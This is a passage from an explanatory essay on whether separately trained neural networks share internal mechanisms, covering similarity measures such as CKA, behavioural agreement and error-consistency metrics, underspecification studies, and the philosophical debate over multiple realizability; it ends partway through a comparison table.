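# Behavioural equivalence and mechanistic sameness in claims that neural networks learn universal representations

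## Comparing networks and the claim of universality

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the program does well on a set of examples. Two training runs that differ only in random details end with different numbers, but the resulting networks often do about equally well and give mostly the same answers. Many researchers suspect that such networks also work alike inside, a claim they call universality. On this view, the networks pick out the same properties of their inputs and combine them in the same ways.

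Testing the claim of universality requires a way to compare the insides of two networks and a way to check that the comparison is right. Researchers have often used the networks' outputs for this check, reasoning that networks with similar outputs probably work in similar ways. The main objection to that inference is what philosophers call multiple realizability, the thesis that different mechanisms can produce the same function.

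### What is inside a network

A network is a chain of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write this chain as a composed function, $f = f^{(L)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$. Each number in a layer's output belongs to one neuron, and its value for a particular input is that neuron's activation. The weights are the strengths of the connections between neurons in one layer and those in the next. They change during training and are fixed afterwards, whereas the activations change with every input.

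In the last step, the readout layer turns the final activations into logits, one raw score for each possible answer. A standard formula then converts the logits into probabilities. The possible answers are categories such as "truck" in an image classifier, and the words and word fragments of the vocabulary in a language model. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls a language model's readout weights the unembedding matrix. "Output" can mean the full list of scores or only the top-scoring answer, and two networks that always pick the same answer may still differ in how strongly they favour it.

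The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed will usually end at different weights.

Individual weights and activations mean little to a human reader, so researchers look for larger units. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, and others that respond to dog heads or cars. They call such units features. A feature need not be a single neuron, because one neuron can respond to several different things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues therefore identify features with directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights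 that connect them. In one example, a car detector combines window features in the upper part of its field of view with wheel features in the lower part.

The definition of a feature is less settled than that of a circuit. For Rai and colleagues, a feature is a property of the input that a human can interpret and that the activations encode. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, define features as the units of a representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, whether or not a human can interpret them. The difference matters for universality because two networks might share every feature that humans can interpret and differ in the rest.

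Researchers who already have a property in mind can search for it with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict, say, whether the input text is in French. A good score suggests that the activations carry the information. Bereska and Gavves repeat the common warning that the score may reflect what the probe learned more than what the network represents. A good score also does not show that the network's later layers use the information.

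### From activations to a similarity score

To compare two whole networks, researchers feed both the same inputs and record the neurons' activations at a chosen layer. This produces a matrix for each network, with one row per input and one column per neuron, which the technical literature calls a "representation". Subtracting one matrix from the other does not work because the layers may have different numbers of neurons, and the order of the neurons is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the seventh column in one matrix to correspond to the seventh in the other.

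Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoid this problem by first comparing the inputs with each other within each network. A made-up example with three images and two neurons per layer illustrates the steps. The activations below are centred, meaning that each neuron's average has been subtracted so that its column sums to zero.

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C |
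|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Black cat | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, −3) |
| Truck | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (−2, 0) |

For any two images, multiply their activations neuron by neuron and add up the products. The result is large and positive when the network gives the two images similar activations and negative when it gives them opposed ones. Doing this for every pair in network A produces a table of pairwise similarities, which in matrix notation is $XX^{\mathsf T}$, where $X$ is the representation:

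| Network A | Tabby cat | Black cat | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Black cat | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Truck | −2 | −2 | 4 |

The table has one row and one column per input, regardless of the layer's width, so tables from different networks can be compared cell by cell. Network B's neurons respond quite differently from A's to the three images, but the two tables are identical because B's activations are A's rotated by 90 degrees.

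Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, condenses the match between two such tables into one number. For centred representations $X$ and $Y$ of the same inputs,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator equals what one gets by multiplying the two similarity tables cell by cell and summing. The denominator rescales the result so that it runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for tables that are the same up to a constant factor.

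Rotating a representation, reflecting it or reordering its neurons (all orthogonal transformations) thus doesn't change the CKA score, and neither does multiplying every activation by the same positive number. Stretching some directions more than others does change the score. For example, network C is network A with the second neuron's activations tripled, and the CKA between A and C is 72/120, or 0.6.

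Whether it should be 0.6 is disputed. Suppose that the next layer in C gives the second neuron a third of the weight it has in A. The tripling then cancels, and A and C produce the same output for every input. Kornblith and colleagues generalize this argument. A following layer can undo any invertible linear change to a representation, so one might want a measure that ignores all such changes. They reject the idea for two main reasons. First, when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs in the comparison, such a measure gives essentially every pair of representations the same score. Second, training is sensitive to stretching, because it learns the high-variance directions first. In their experiments, networks from different seeds also tended to agree on which directions were large, and a measure that ignores stretching would miss that agreement.

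"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" supports centered kernel alignment (CKA) with a sanity check on ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier, each trained from different random starting weights. The test was whether a similarity measure would match each layer of one copy to the layer at the same depth in another. Linear CKA did so 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for several variants of canonical correlation analysis, an older statistical method. All the measures did reasonably well on Transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

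This is good evidence that CKA can find corresponding layers. It is weaker evidence of how alike those layers are, because a measure can rank the right layer first every time even if a score of 0.6 or 0.9 has no particular meaning. The check also assumes that layers at the same depth should match, which is plausible for identical architectures but builds a little universality into the test. Kornblith and colleagues themselves call the measurement of representational similarity "an ill-defined problem", because it is unclear which aspects of a representation a measure should capture. Klabunde and colleagues list six families of change that a measure might ignore, and say the choice depends on the use. For example, rotation is harmless in most networks but ruins a representation built so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright".

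### The universality hypothesis

Olah and colleagues made three claims that they called speculative. The first two were that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and that weights connect features into circuits. The third, universality, was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. It was mainly a couple of low-level visual features that recurred in different image classifiers.

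"Analogous" is vague, and later work split the claim in two. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) define strong universality as the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that common principles govern what networks learn, but the particular features and circuits that implement them in a given network are partly arbitrary. Bereska and Gavves adopt the same division and attribute the arbitrariness to the seed, the architecture and the training settings. In the small networks that Chughtai and colleagues studied, only the weak version held. Each network learned some of a limited set of possible features, and the seed affected which ones.

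The content of the weak version depends on how specific the shared principles are. The next network could refute the claim that "all these networks use one of six known features", but not the claim that "all these networks exploit regularities in the data". Rai and colleagues treat universality as a matter of degree, to be reported as the share of features or circuits that recur, which at least requires researchers to give a number.

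Working out by hand what a network does is slow, and researchers have done much of it on small models in the hope that the findings carry over to the large models people use. The findings should carry over if universality holds. If it fails, Rai and colleagues point out, each model and each task needs its own investigation. In that case, Chughtai and colleagues would shift effort from small models to automated methods that work directly on large ones.

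Olah and colleagues compare the study of neural networks to cell biology, which is worth doing as a general science because cells in different species share their parts. If every species had unrelated organelles, biologists would study only a few important species. Strong universality would allow something like a periodic table of visual features, which researchers could fill in once and consult for every new model. Without it, they would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also allow for intermediate cases, where only some lessons transfer, and they do not think the study of circuits would have to end if universality were false.

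### Outputs as a stand-in

High similarity scores between separately trained networks may support universality, but networks that have learned different features can also score highly. Olah and colleagues give the example of one network with a detector for fur texture and another with a sophisticated detector for dog bodies. On ordinary photographs of dogs the two would activate together, so any measure based on correlated activations would match them, even though a photograph of a fur coat should activate only the fur detector. Chughtai and colleagues raise the same concern about similarity measures in general, and doubt whether these methods "truly measure what we want".

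The usual way to settle such a doubt is to test the measure on cases where the right answer is known, as a thermometer maker does with boiling water. Almost no such cases exist for representations, because researchers know how alike two representations really are only in a few tiny networks that they have completely reverse-engineered.

Outputs are the obvious substitute. They are easy to collect, often without access to the network's internals, and they need no alignment, because the column for "cat" means cat in both networks. Klabunde and colleagues note that researchers can use this clear meaning to validate measures of internal similarity, and some benchmarks now do this. The reasoning holds in one direction. If two networks give different outputs for the same inputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final readout layer accounts for the whole difference.

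Two networks can behave identically and still represent their inputs differently. Networks A and C give the same output for every input, but their CKA is 0.6. A high CKA doesn't guarantee matching outputs either. If A's readout is attached to B's activations without being rotated to match, the outputs can change while CKA stays at 1. Klabunde and colleagues add that, in practice, two networks may agree on a test set only because its inputs are easy, and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

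Still, Rai and colleagues observe that asking whether two models share a circuit for some behaviour makes sense only if both models show the behaviour, so a comparison of mechanisms has to begin with a comparison of outputs. A mechanism here means the internal parts of a network and the causal steps by which they turn an input into an output. This leaves open whether the same output implies the same mechanism and, if it does not, what we can still learn about mechanisms from outputs.

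## Behavioural equivalence: identical functions, identical test answers, equal accuracy

Researchers who call two networks behaviourally equivalent may mean several things. The strongest claim is that the networks give the same output for every possible input. A weaker claim is that they do so for every input that the data distribution, the source of the training and test examples, can produce. A still weaker claim is that they give the same outputs on a finite test set. The weakest is that they have equal accuracy, meaning that they get the same share of the test set right. Anyone arguing from outputs to mechanisms must first state which of these claims they rely on.

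### From every possible input to a single score

A made-up task shows how much the four notions differ. Several classifiers must classify whole numbers as even or odd. The data distribution is uniform over the whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the test set contains ten of them: 3, 8, 15, 22, 37, 41, 56, 60, 74 and 99.

Classifier F classifies every whole number correctly. G is correct up to 99 and answers "odd" for anything larger, so F and G agree on every number the distribution can produce but disagree on 100. H is correct on every number except 64. Since 64 is not in the test set, F and H give the same ten test answers, but the distribution will eventually produce a 64, and their answers will then differ. J gets 3 and 8 wrong, and K gets 74 and 99 wrong, so both score 80% but give different answers to four of the ten questions.

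| Notion | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same on every possible input | $f(x)=g(x)$ for all $x$ | F and a copy of F |
| Same on every input the distribution can produce | $f(x)=g(x)$ whenever $P(x)>0$ | F and G |
| Same on a finite test set | $f(x_i)=g(x_i)$ for $i=1,\dots,n$ | F and H |
| Equal accuracy | same number of correct answers | J and K |

Each condition implies the ones below it, as long as the test inputs come from the distribution. (F and G would differ on a test set of numbers above 99.) The first three conditions each have a strict and a loose version, depending on whether $f(x)$ means the full list of scores or only the top answer.

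Testing cannot establish that two realistic networks compute identical functions, because there are too many possible inputs. The number of possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 360,000 digits, and nearly all of those images look like static. Researchers have to argue from the weights instead. For example, networks A and C in the previous section compute the same function because the next layer exactly cancels the tripling of one neuron's activations.

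Inputs that a network will never receive in use, such as static, often don't matter to users, but they can help show how the network works because they can distinguish strategies that give the same answers on ordinary inputs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, point out that neuroscientists made significant progress in understanding the visual system with artificial bar-like stimuli, and they test image classifiers on line drawings and silhouettes for the same reason.

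### Counting disagreements

Separately trained networks rarely give identical answers to a whole test set, so researchers measure how often they differ. Disagreement is the share of test inputs on which the top answers conflict:

$$d(f,g)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{f(x_i)\neq g(x_i)\}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Test-set agreement is $1-d$. For J and K, disagreement is 0.4.

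Two classifiers' error rates limit how often they can disagree. If the rates are $e_f$ and $e_g$, the classifiers must disagree on at least $|e_f-e_g|$ of the inputs and can disagree on at most $e_f+e_g$ (or on all of them, if that sum exceeds 1). Two classifiers with 99% accuracy therefore agree on at least 98% of the test set, however little they have in common. One of the corrections that Klabunde and colleagues list rescales disagreement so that 0 is the least the two error rates allow and 1 is the most. J and K score 1 because they disagree on 40% of inputs, the most that two classifiers with 80% accuracy can.

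In practice too, models with equal accuracy can disagree on many questions. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compares language models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines, and on GPQA, which has 448 expert-level science questions. Among models with accuracy above 60%, pairs gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 32% of the GPQA questions. Even pairs with nearly the same accuracy differed substantially. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates the extreme with two seeds that both reach 60% accuracy while only 20% of their predictions overlap. This is the smallest possible overlap at that accuracy, since two classifiers that are each right 60% of the time must both be right on at least 20% of the inputs.

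### Error consistency

A raw agreement figure is hard to interpret because accurate classifiers agree often in any case. Geirhos and colleagues correct for this with a score called error consistency. They record only whether each classifier is right or wrong on each input, then work out the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong, $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$. If classifiers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ erred independently, that share would be

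$$c_{\mathrm{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is the part of the remaining room that the observed overlap fills:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

The formula is Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between human raters. It is 1 when two classifiers err on exactly the same inputs, 0 when their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and negative when they overlap less than that.

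If two classifiers are each 90% accurate and err independently, they are both right on 81% of inputs and both wrong on 1%, so the expected overlap $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is 0.82. If the observed overlap is 94%, error consistency is 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67. At 99% accuracy, the overlap expected by chance is already 0.9802, so a similar pair can exceed an unrelated one by at most about two percentage points.

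Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret the score using a model in which the second classifier copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on some share of the inputs and answers independently on the rest. If the two have the same accuracy, $\kappa$ equals the share copied, so it would be 0.67 if one classifier copied two thirds of its results from the other.

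This reading fails when the accuracies differ, because a low $\kappa$ can then mean only that one network is more accurate than the other. Classifiers with accuracies of 95% and 75% must differ in correctness on at least 20% of inputs, so their $\kappa$ is at most about 0.27, even if the worse one gets wrong every input that the better one gets wrong. When exactly one classifier is perfect, $\kappa$ is 0 regardless of which inputs the other gets wrong. When both are perfect, $\kappa$ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

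The score is also noisy. Two classifiers with 99% accuracy on a test set of 1,000 inputs each make ten errors. Their $\kappa$ is about 0.49 if they share five of those errors and about 0.60 if they share six. In simulations with a true $\kappa$ of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 inputs. That is roughly the gap between humans and machines in the best-known comparison of the two, which covered 52 image models.

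When Klein and colleagues reanalysed that comparison, they confirmed its main finding that humans are more consistent with each other than models are with humans. The ranking of the models was less certain, since every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten models by error consistency could have been the second best. Klein and colleagues recommend testing each classifier on at least 1,000 inputs, with an accuracy of around 75% and no higher than 90%. Many models now exceed 90% on standard tests, so a useful comparison needs harder inputs.

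Geirhos and colleagues regard consistent errors as necessary for two systems to share a strategy, but not as proof that they do. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which always return the same sorted list but use different steps. Low consistency is more useful as evidence because it suggests that the strategies differ. In their experiments, image classifiers were more consistent with one another than humans were with other humans, but consistency between classifiers and humans was close to zero on line drawings and on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They concluded that humans and these networks probably use very different strategies.

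Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer a classifier gave. If one network calls a cat a dog and another calls it a truck, the pair counts as consistent. This makes no difference when there are only two possible answers, but with more it discards useful evidence, because two networks that make the same odd mistake are more likely to have something in common than two that are both wrong in different ways.

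*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On questions from the HELM benchmark, each with three wrong options, random guessing would produce a match a third of the time, but real models matched far more often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both missed about 22% of the questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The two models have no publicly stated connection, though a match this close is hard to explain without one. More accurate models tended to have more correlated errors.

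Newer scores account for which answer each model chooses when they correct for chance agreement. CAPA, the score in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), extends error consistency by using the probabilities that models assign to the options, so it reflects both which answer a model prefers and how strongly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts only shared wrong answers and estimates the chance level separately for each question, from how often the other models in the sample agree on the same wrong option. This corrects for trick questions, where most models choose the same tempting answer and a match between any two of them is weak evidence that those two are especially similar.

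### What a finite test set can show

Suppose that two networks agree on every one of $n$ test inputs, drawn at random from the data distribution. They may still disagree on some share $p$ of the whole distribution. The probability that a sample of $n$ inputs contains no disagreement is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

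If a test of 1,000 inputs finds no disagreements, the true disagreement rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. With 10,000 inputs, the bound falls to about 0.03%. If the true rate were higher than the bound, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one disagreement.

The bound shrinks as the test set grows but never reaches zero, so no test set can show that two networks agree on everything the distribution produces. Tests are most likely to miss disagreements on rare kinds of input. If a certain sentence structure occurs once in 10,000 inputs and two networks disagree every time it does, a test of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of finding no disagreement.

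The bound also holds only for the distribution that supplied the test inputs. If no input is more than $w$ times as likely under a second distribution, the disagreement rate there is at most $w$ times as high. With $w=50$ and a test of 1,000 inputs that found no disagreements, the bound rises from 0.3% to 15%. There is no guarantee for inputs that the first distribution never produces.

A finite test set can also make networks look more different than they are. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 runs of fine-tuning BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on a paraphrase task. Fine-tuning means training an existing network further on a specific task. For the smaller version of BERT, accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation over the whole distribution was only 0.21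 points. Most of the differences between runs came from the particular examples in the test set, and the runs that did best on one set of examples were barely better than average on another. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so those runs did differ in quality.

### Agreement on the test set, divergence elsewhere

The classic demonstration that models can agree on a test set and still differ greatly also used BERT. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, and only the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples varied.

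The copies were close to interchangeable by any of the usual functional measures. On the standard test of 9,815 sentence pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. Copies that give the same label are either both right or both wrong, so $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ for a typical pair must be at least 0.931. At 84% accuracy the chance level is about 0.73, so error consistency is at least 0.74.

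McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which simple shortcuts fail. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that predicts implication whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first will get this wrong. On pairs with subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% (chance is 50%). Ordinary sentence pairs had not revealed this difference because a word-matching shortcut works on most of them.

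The copies diverged mainly on one of the six main HANS categories and performed fairly consistently on the other five. A researcher who had tested only those five would have had further evidence that the networks were the same. The shared errors on the standard test also need careful interpretation, because some of the 526 examples that all 100 copies missed are arguably mislabelled. Two networks that answer a mislabelled example correctly are both marked wrong, which raises their error consistency although neither made a mistake.

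Later work connected the behavioural split to the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the more successful copies as using syntax and the others as using something close to word-matching. It also cites a finding that sorting the 100 copies by their score on the difficult category gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by region of weight space. One can move between the weights of two copies in the same group without passing through weights that perform much worse, but a barrier of such weights separates the two groups.

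D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The procedure selects only for performance on that distribution, so which of these networks it returns depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed.

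They distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which the training data reward a shortcut. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and a network that relies on the marks may score better on the test set than one that ignores them. Every run should then learn to rely on the marks. With underspecification, good and bad networks score equally well on the test set, and runs differ in what they learn.

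D'Amour and colleagues trained an image classifier called ResNet-50 from 50 seeds. Accuracy on the standard ImageNet test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the images. Pairs of runs disagreed on 16% of the ImageNet test and on 51% of ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

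Some of that last increase was expected because accuracy on ObjectNet was just 26%, and networks that are often wrong can disagree more. Dividing disagreement by the maximum that the average accuracies allow gives about 0.33 for ImageNet and 0.51 for ObjectNet, so disagreement still rose after this adjustment. For a larger model fine-tuned from 30 seeds, raw disagreement rose from 6% to 25%, but the adjusted figures are about 0.23 and 0.26, so nearly all of the rise accompanied lower accuracy. The evidence for underspecification in the larger model is that its accuracy on ObjectNet varied between runs by more than it would if errors were random.

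Two networks that detect eye disease from retinal photographs were identical except for the seed of their fine-tuning. Their confidence in their diagnoses was nearly the same for each of the four camera types in the training data, but diverged markedly for a fifth type.

The same pattern appears in newer, larger networks. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition system built on a language model with two billion parameters, using six seeds. As in the BERT study, all the runs started from the same released weights. On held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, the source of the training data, the share of words transcribed wrongly varied by 0.04 percentage points between runs. On Common Voice, a different collection, it varied by 8.57 points, and the run with the best LibriSpeech score did worst. A version with eight billion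 parameters showed a smaller gap over three seeds, varying by 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice.

When Ginjala and colleagues expanded their accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the statistical uncertainty about each run's result shrank ninefold, but the spread between runs stayed almost the same. More varied training data did more to reduce the seed's influence. With 460 hours of training speech, the seed had a larger effect than the degree of audio compression, a major design choice, in 23 of 30 comparisons of fairness between groups of speakers. With 960 hours of more varied recordings, it had a larger effect in only 6.

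The initial weights and the order of the training data, two possible sources of randomness, seem to matter about equally. In the experiments of *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), both affected accuracy outside the training distribution, by at least 10% in a plurality of the models and by more than 90% in the most extreme case, though neither affected accuracy on the training distribution.

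The best evidence on the other side comes from comparisons of full output probabilities on ordinary text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, trained language models from different seeds and measured how far apart their predictions for the next token (a word or word fragment) were. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

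$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_{w}p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

where $p(w)$ and $q(w)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to token $w$. It is zero only if the models assign the same probability to every token, which makes it stricter than comparing top answers. The models first converged sharply, then moved apart, and then slowly converged again. Larger models came back together faster late in training, and the smaller ones never did.

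This suggests that scale may bring separately trained language models closer to computing the same function, at least on the kind of text they learned from. But Fehlauer and colleagues found that the models converged faster and more reliably on frequent tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of", than on rare tokens and content words. Frequent tokens dominate an average over text, so two models can have a low average divergence and still differ considerably on unusual text, where test sets also have the fewest examples.

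The BERT copies and the speech models compute different functions that nearly agree on one distribution, and a well-chosen test can tell them apart, so none of these experiments shows two networks computing the same function in different ways. The experiments are a strong objection to inferring a shared mechanism from test-set agreement, but they leave open whether that inference would be safe for networks that agree on every possible input. No further test of outputs could answer that question.

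## Multiple realizability: one function, many mechanisms

Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1960s about multiple realizability, the thesis that quite different physical states can "realize" the same functional state. The thesis began as an objection to a theory about pain. The later debate has largely concerned what counts as the same function and what counts as a different way of performing it. Both questions also arise for neural networks.

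### From pain to money

By the 1960s, some philosophers held that every kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. Hilary Putnam replied in 1967 that this theory requires a great deal. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, a reprint of that paper, points out that one physical-chemical state would have to occur in every creature that is in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and in no creature that cannot feel pain. Any extraterrestrial that can feel pain would need it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument in three steps:

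1. Distinct kinds of physical state can realize at least some kinds of mental state.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realize a mental kind, that mental kind is not identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics have to reject one of them. Putnam offered the first premise as an empirical claim that was probably true. He granted that the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately into virtually identical structures, and that evolution might have converged on a single pain state in the same way. But the identity theory covers every mental state, so it is false if even one, such as hunger, has a different physical basis in octopuses and mammals. Its defenders could still define "state X or state Y" as a single physical state, but Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc.

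Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state, defined by its role in a table that gives the probability of each next state and motor output for each internal state and sensory input. Function here covers more than behaviour, since two systems can produce the same outputs while passing through different internal states. He thought similar behaviour gave some reason to expect a similar table, and "a much weaker reason to suspect similarities in the actual physical details". By 1988 he was using multiple realizability against his own theory, arguing that systems in different computational states can share a mental state.

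Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science above basic physics. Suppose economics has a law that situations of kind $S_1$ bring about situations of kind $S_2$. On the account of reduction that Fodor attacked, reducing this law to physics takes two "bridge laws" and a physical law:

$$S_1x \leftrightarrow P_1x,\qquad S_2x \leftrightarrow P_2x,\qquad P_1x \to P_2x$$

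Reducing economics to physics would require every economic kind to match a physical kind as a matter of law. But Fodor argued that the special sciences often make good generalizations about events with nothing physical in common. His example was Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. People pay with strings of wampum, dollar bills or signed cheques, and a physical description of all these payments would be a long list joined by "or". No such list appears in a law of physics. Fodor accepted that each payment is a physical event, but thought that a match between "monetary exchange" and a physical kind would be "an accident on a cosmic scale". He suspected that psychology was in the same position, because nervous systems may achieve the same psychological end by many neurological means.

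Temperature is the usual counterexample to the claim that multiple realizability rules out reduction. In a gas, temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid or a plasma it is something else, and a vacuum can have a temperature too. Philosophers of science still treat the explanation of temperature by molecular motion as a textbook reduction. Multiple realization thus rules out a single reduction that covers all cases, but allows a separate one for each kind of case. By the same reasoning, two networks that reach their outputs differently may each have a good explanation.

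### Twenty million model circuits

The best-known biological case comes from *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, in which Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the pyloric circuit, a small group of neurons that drives a rhythm in the stomach of lobsters and other crustaceans. They varied the properties of the model's three cells and the strengths of the connections between them, testing more than 20 million combinations. About 450,000 of these, or 2%, produced a rhythm that met all the criteria drawn from recordings of real lobsters. Within that group, widely different settings gave nearly indistinguishable rhythms.

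Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) cite the result in *Not all solutions are created equal* as a precedent for artificial networks, where many settings of the weights also produce the same input–output function. The rhythm did constrain the circuit, since 98% of the combinations failed to produce it. All 20 million versions had the same three cells and possible connections. We can describe the successful ones as 450,000 mechanisms or as one mechanism with 450,000 settings, and the simulations cannot show which description is better.

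### What counts as a different mechanism

Bechtel and Mundale (1999) argued that philosophers had created much of the apparent variety by describing minds coarsely and brains finely. A philosopher who uses "hunger" for both a human's state and an octopus's ignores many differences between the two states, then counts every small difference between the brains. They held that this mismatch disappears when minds and brains are described at the same level of detail. They pointed to vision research, where neuroscientists routinely study the brains of other species to work out the parts of the human visual system.

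The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several replies to the charge of uneven description. Lawrence Shapiro noted that these studies compare structures inherited from a common ancestor, where one would least expect different mechanisms. Carrie Figdor observed that neuroscientists have their own word, "degeneracy", for different structures that perform the same function. They need it because brain scans sometimes show different areas active in different people doing the same task, or in one person doing it twice. The charge is therefore a good reason to distrust casual examples, but it does not show that multiple realization never happens.

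Shapiro's point about ancestry applies to some of the evidence on neural networks. The BERT copies that McCoy and colleagues compared, and the speech models of Ginjala and colleagues, started from shared pretrained weights. Any mechanism these networks share may be inherited from those weights, so it is weak evidence of what networks trained from scratch would learn.

Shapiro (2000) had also raised his own objection, using corkscrews. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design are not two realizations of "corkscrew", because the metal makes no difference to how they remove corks. Different realizations must differ in the properties that enable them to perform the function. This creates a dilemma for defenders of multiple realizability. If two devices share those properties, there is only one realization. If they share few or none of them, the few laws true of both will be "numbingly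 dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice, and scientists will have little reason to put the devices in one category.

Ken Aizawa answered that when several properties jointly produce a result, a change in one can compensate for a change in another and leave the result exactly as it was. The properties that differ then still help cause the result, and the shared result can still be worth studying. The lobster simulations fit this description fairly well, although their rhythms were only nearly identical.

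Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), turned the demand for relevant differences into four criteria. Things of types A and B are multiple realizers of a kind if:

1. one system of classification puts them in the same kind;
2. another system puts them in different kinds;
3. the factors that separate them in the second system are among those that unite them in the first;
4. the relevant variation between them is distinct from the ordinary variation among members of the shared kind.

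Two corkscrews with handles of different colours do not count as multiple realization, because colour plays no part in making something a corkscrew. Handle length does play a part, but a slightly longer handle is only an individual difference. On Polger and Shapiro's account, camera eyes and the compound eyes of insects do meet the criteria. In an experiment on developing ferrets, researchers rerouted the nerves from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The ferrets could see, but clearly worse than ordinary ferrets, so this case does not meet the criteria, because the function had changed along with the mechanism. Polger and Shapiro conclude that multiple realization is real but much less common than philosophers had assumed.

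Mazviita Chirimuuta objected that the fourth criterion would probably exclude many cases of biological robustness, where a system keeps working even though its parts change, and that these cases are interesting in their own right. Other critics asked what happens when scientists disagree about how to classify things. Polger and Shapiro replied that scientific classifications are fallible evidence about real distinctions. This answer is reasonable for a mature science, but it helps less with neural networks because researchers have not yet agreed on what a feature is.

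### Reordered, rescaled or really different

To apply the criteria to networks, we need two that compute exactly the same function. A hypothetical network for the earlier task of classifying whole numbers as even or odd looks only at the last digit. The table compares it with three others that match its answer for every whole number.

| How the other network differs | Role of the difference | Verdict |
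|---|---|---|
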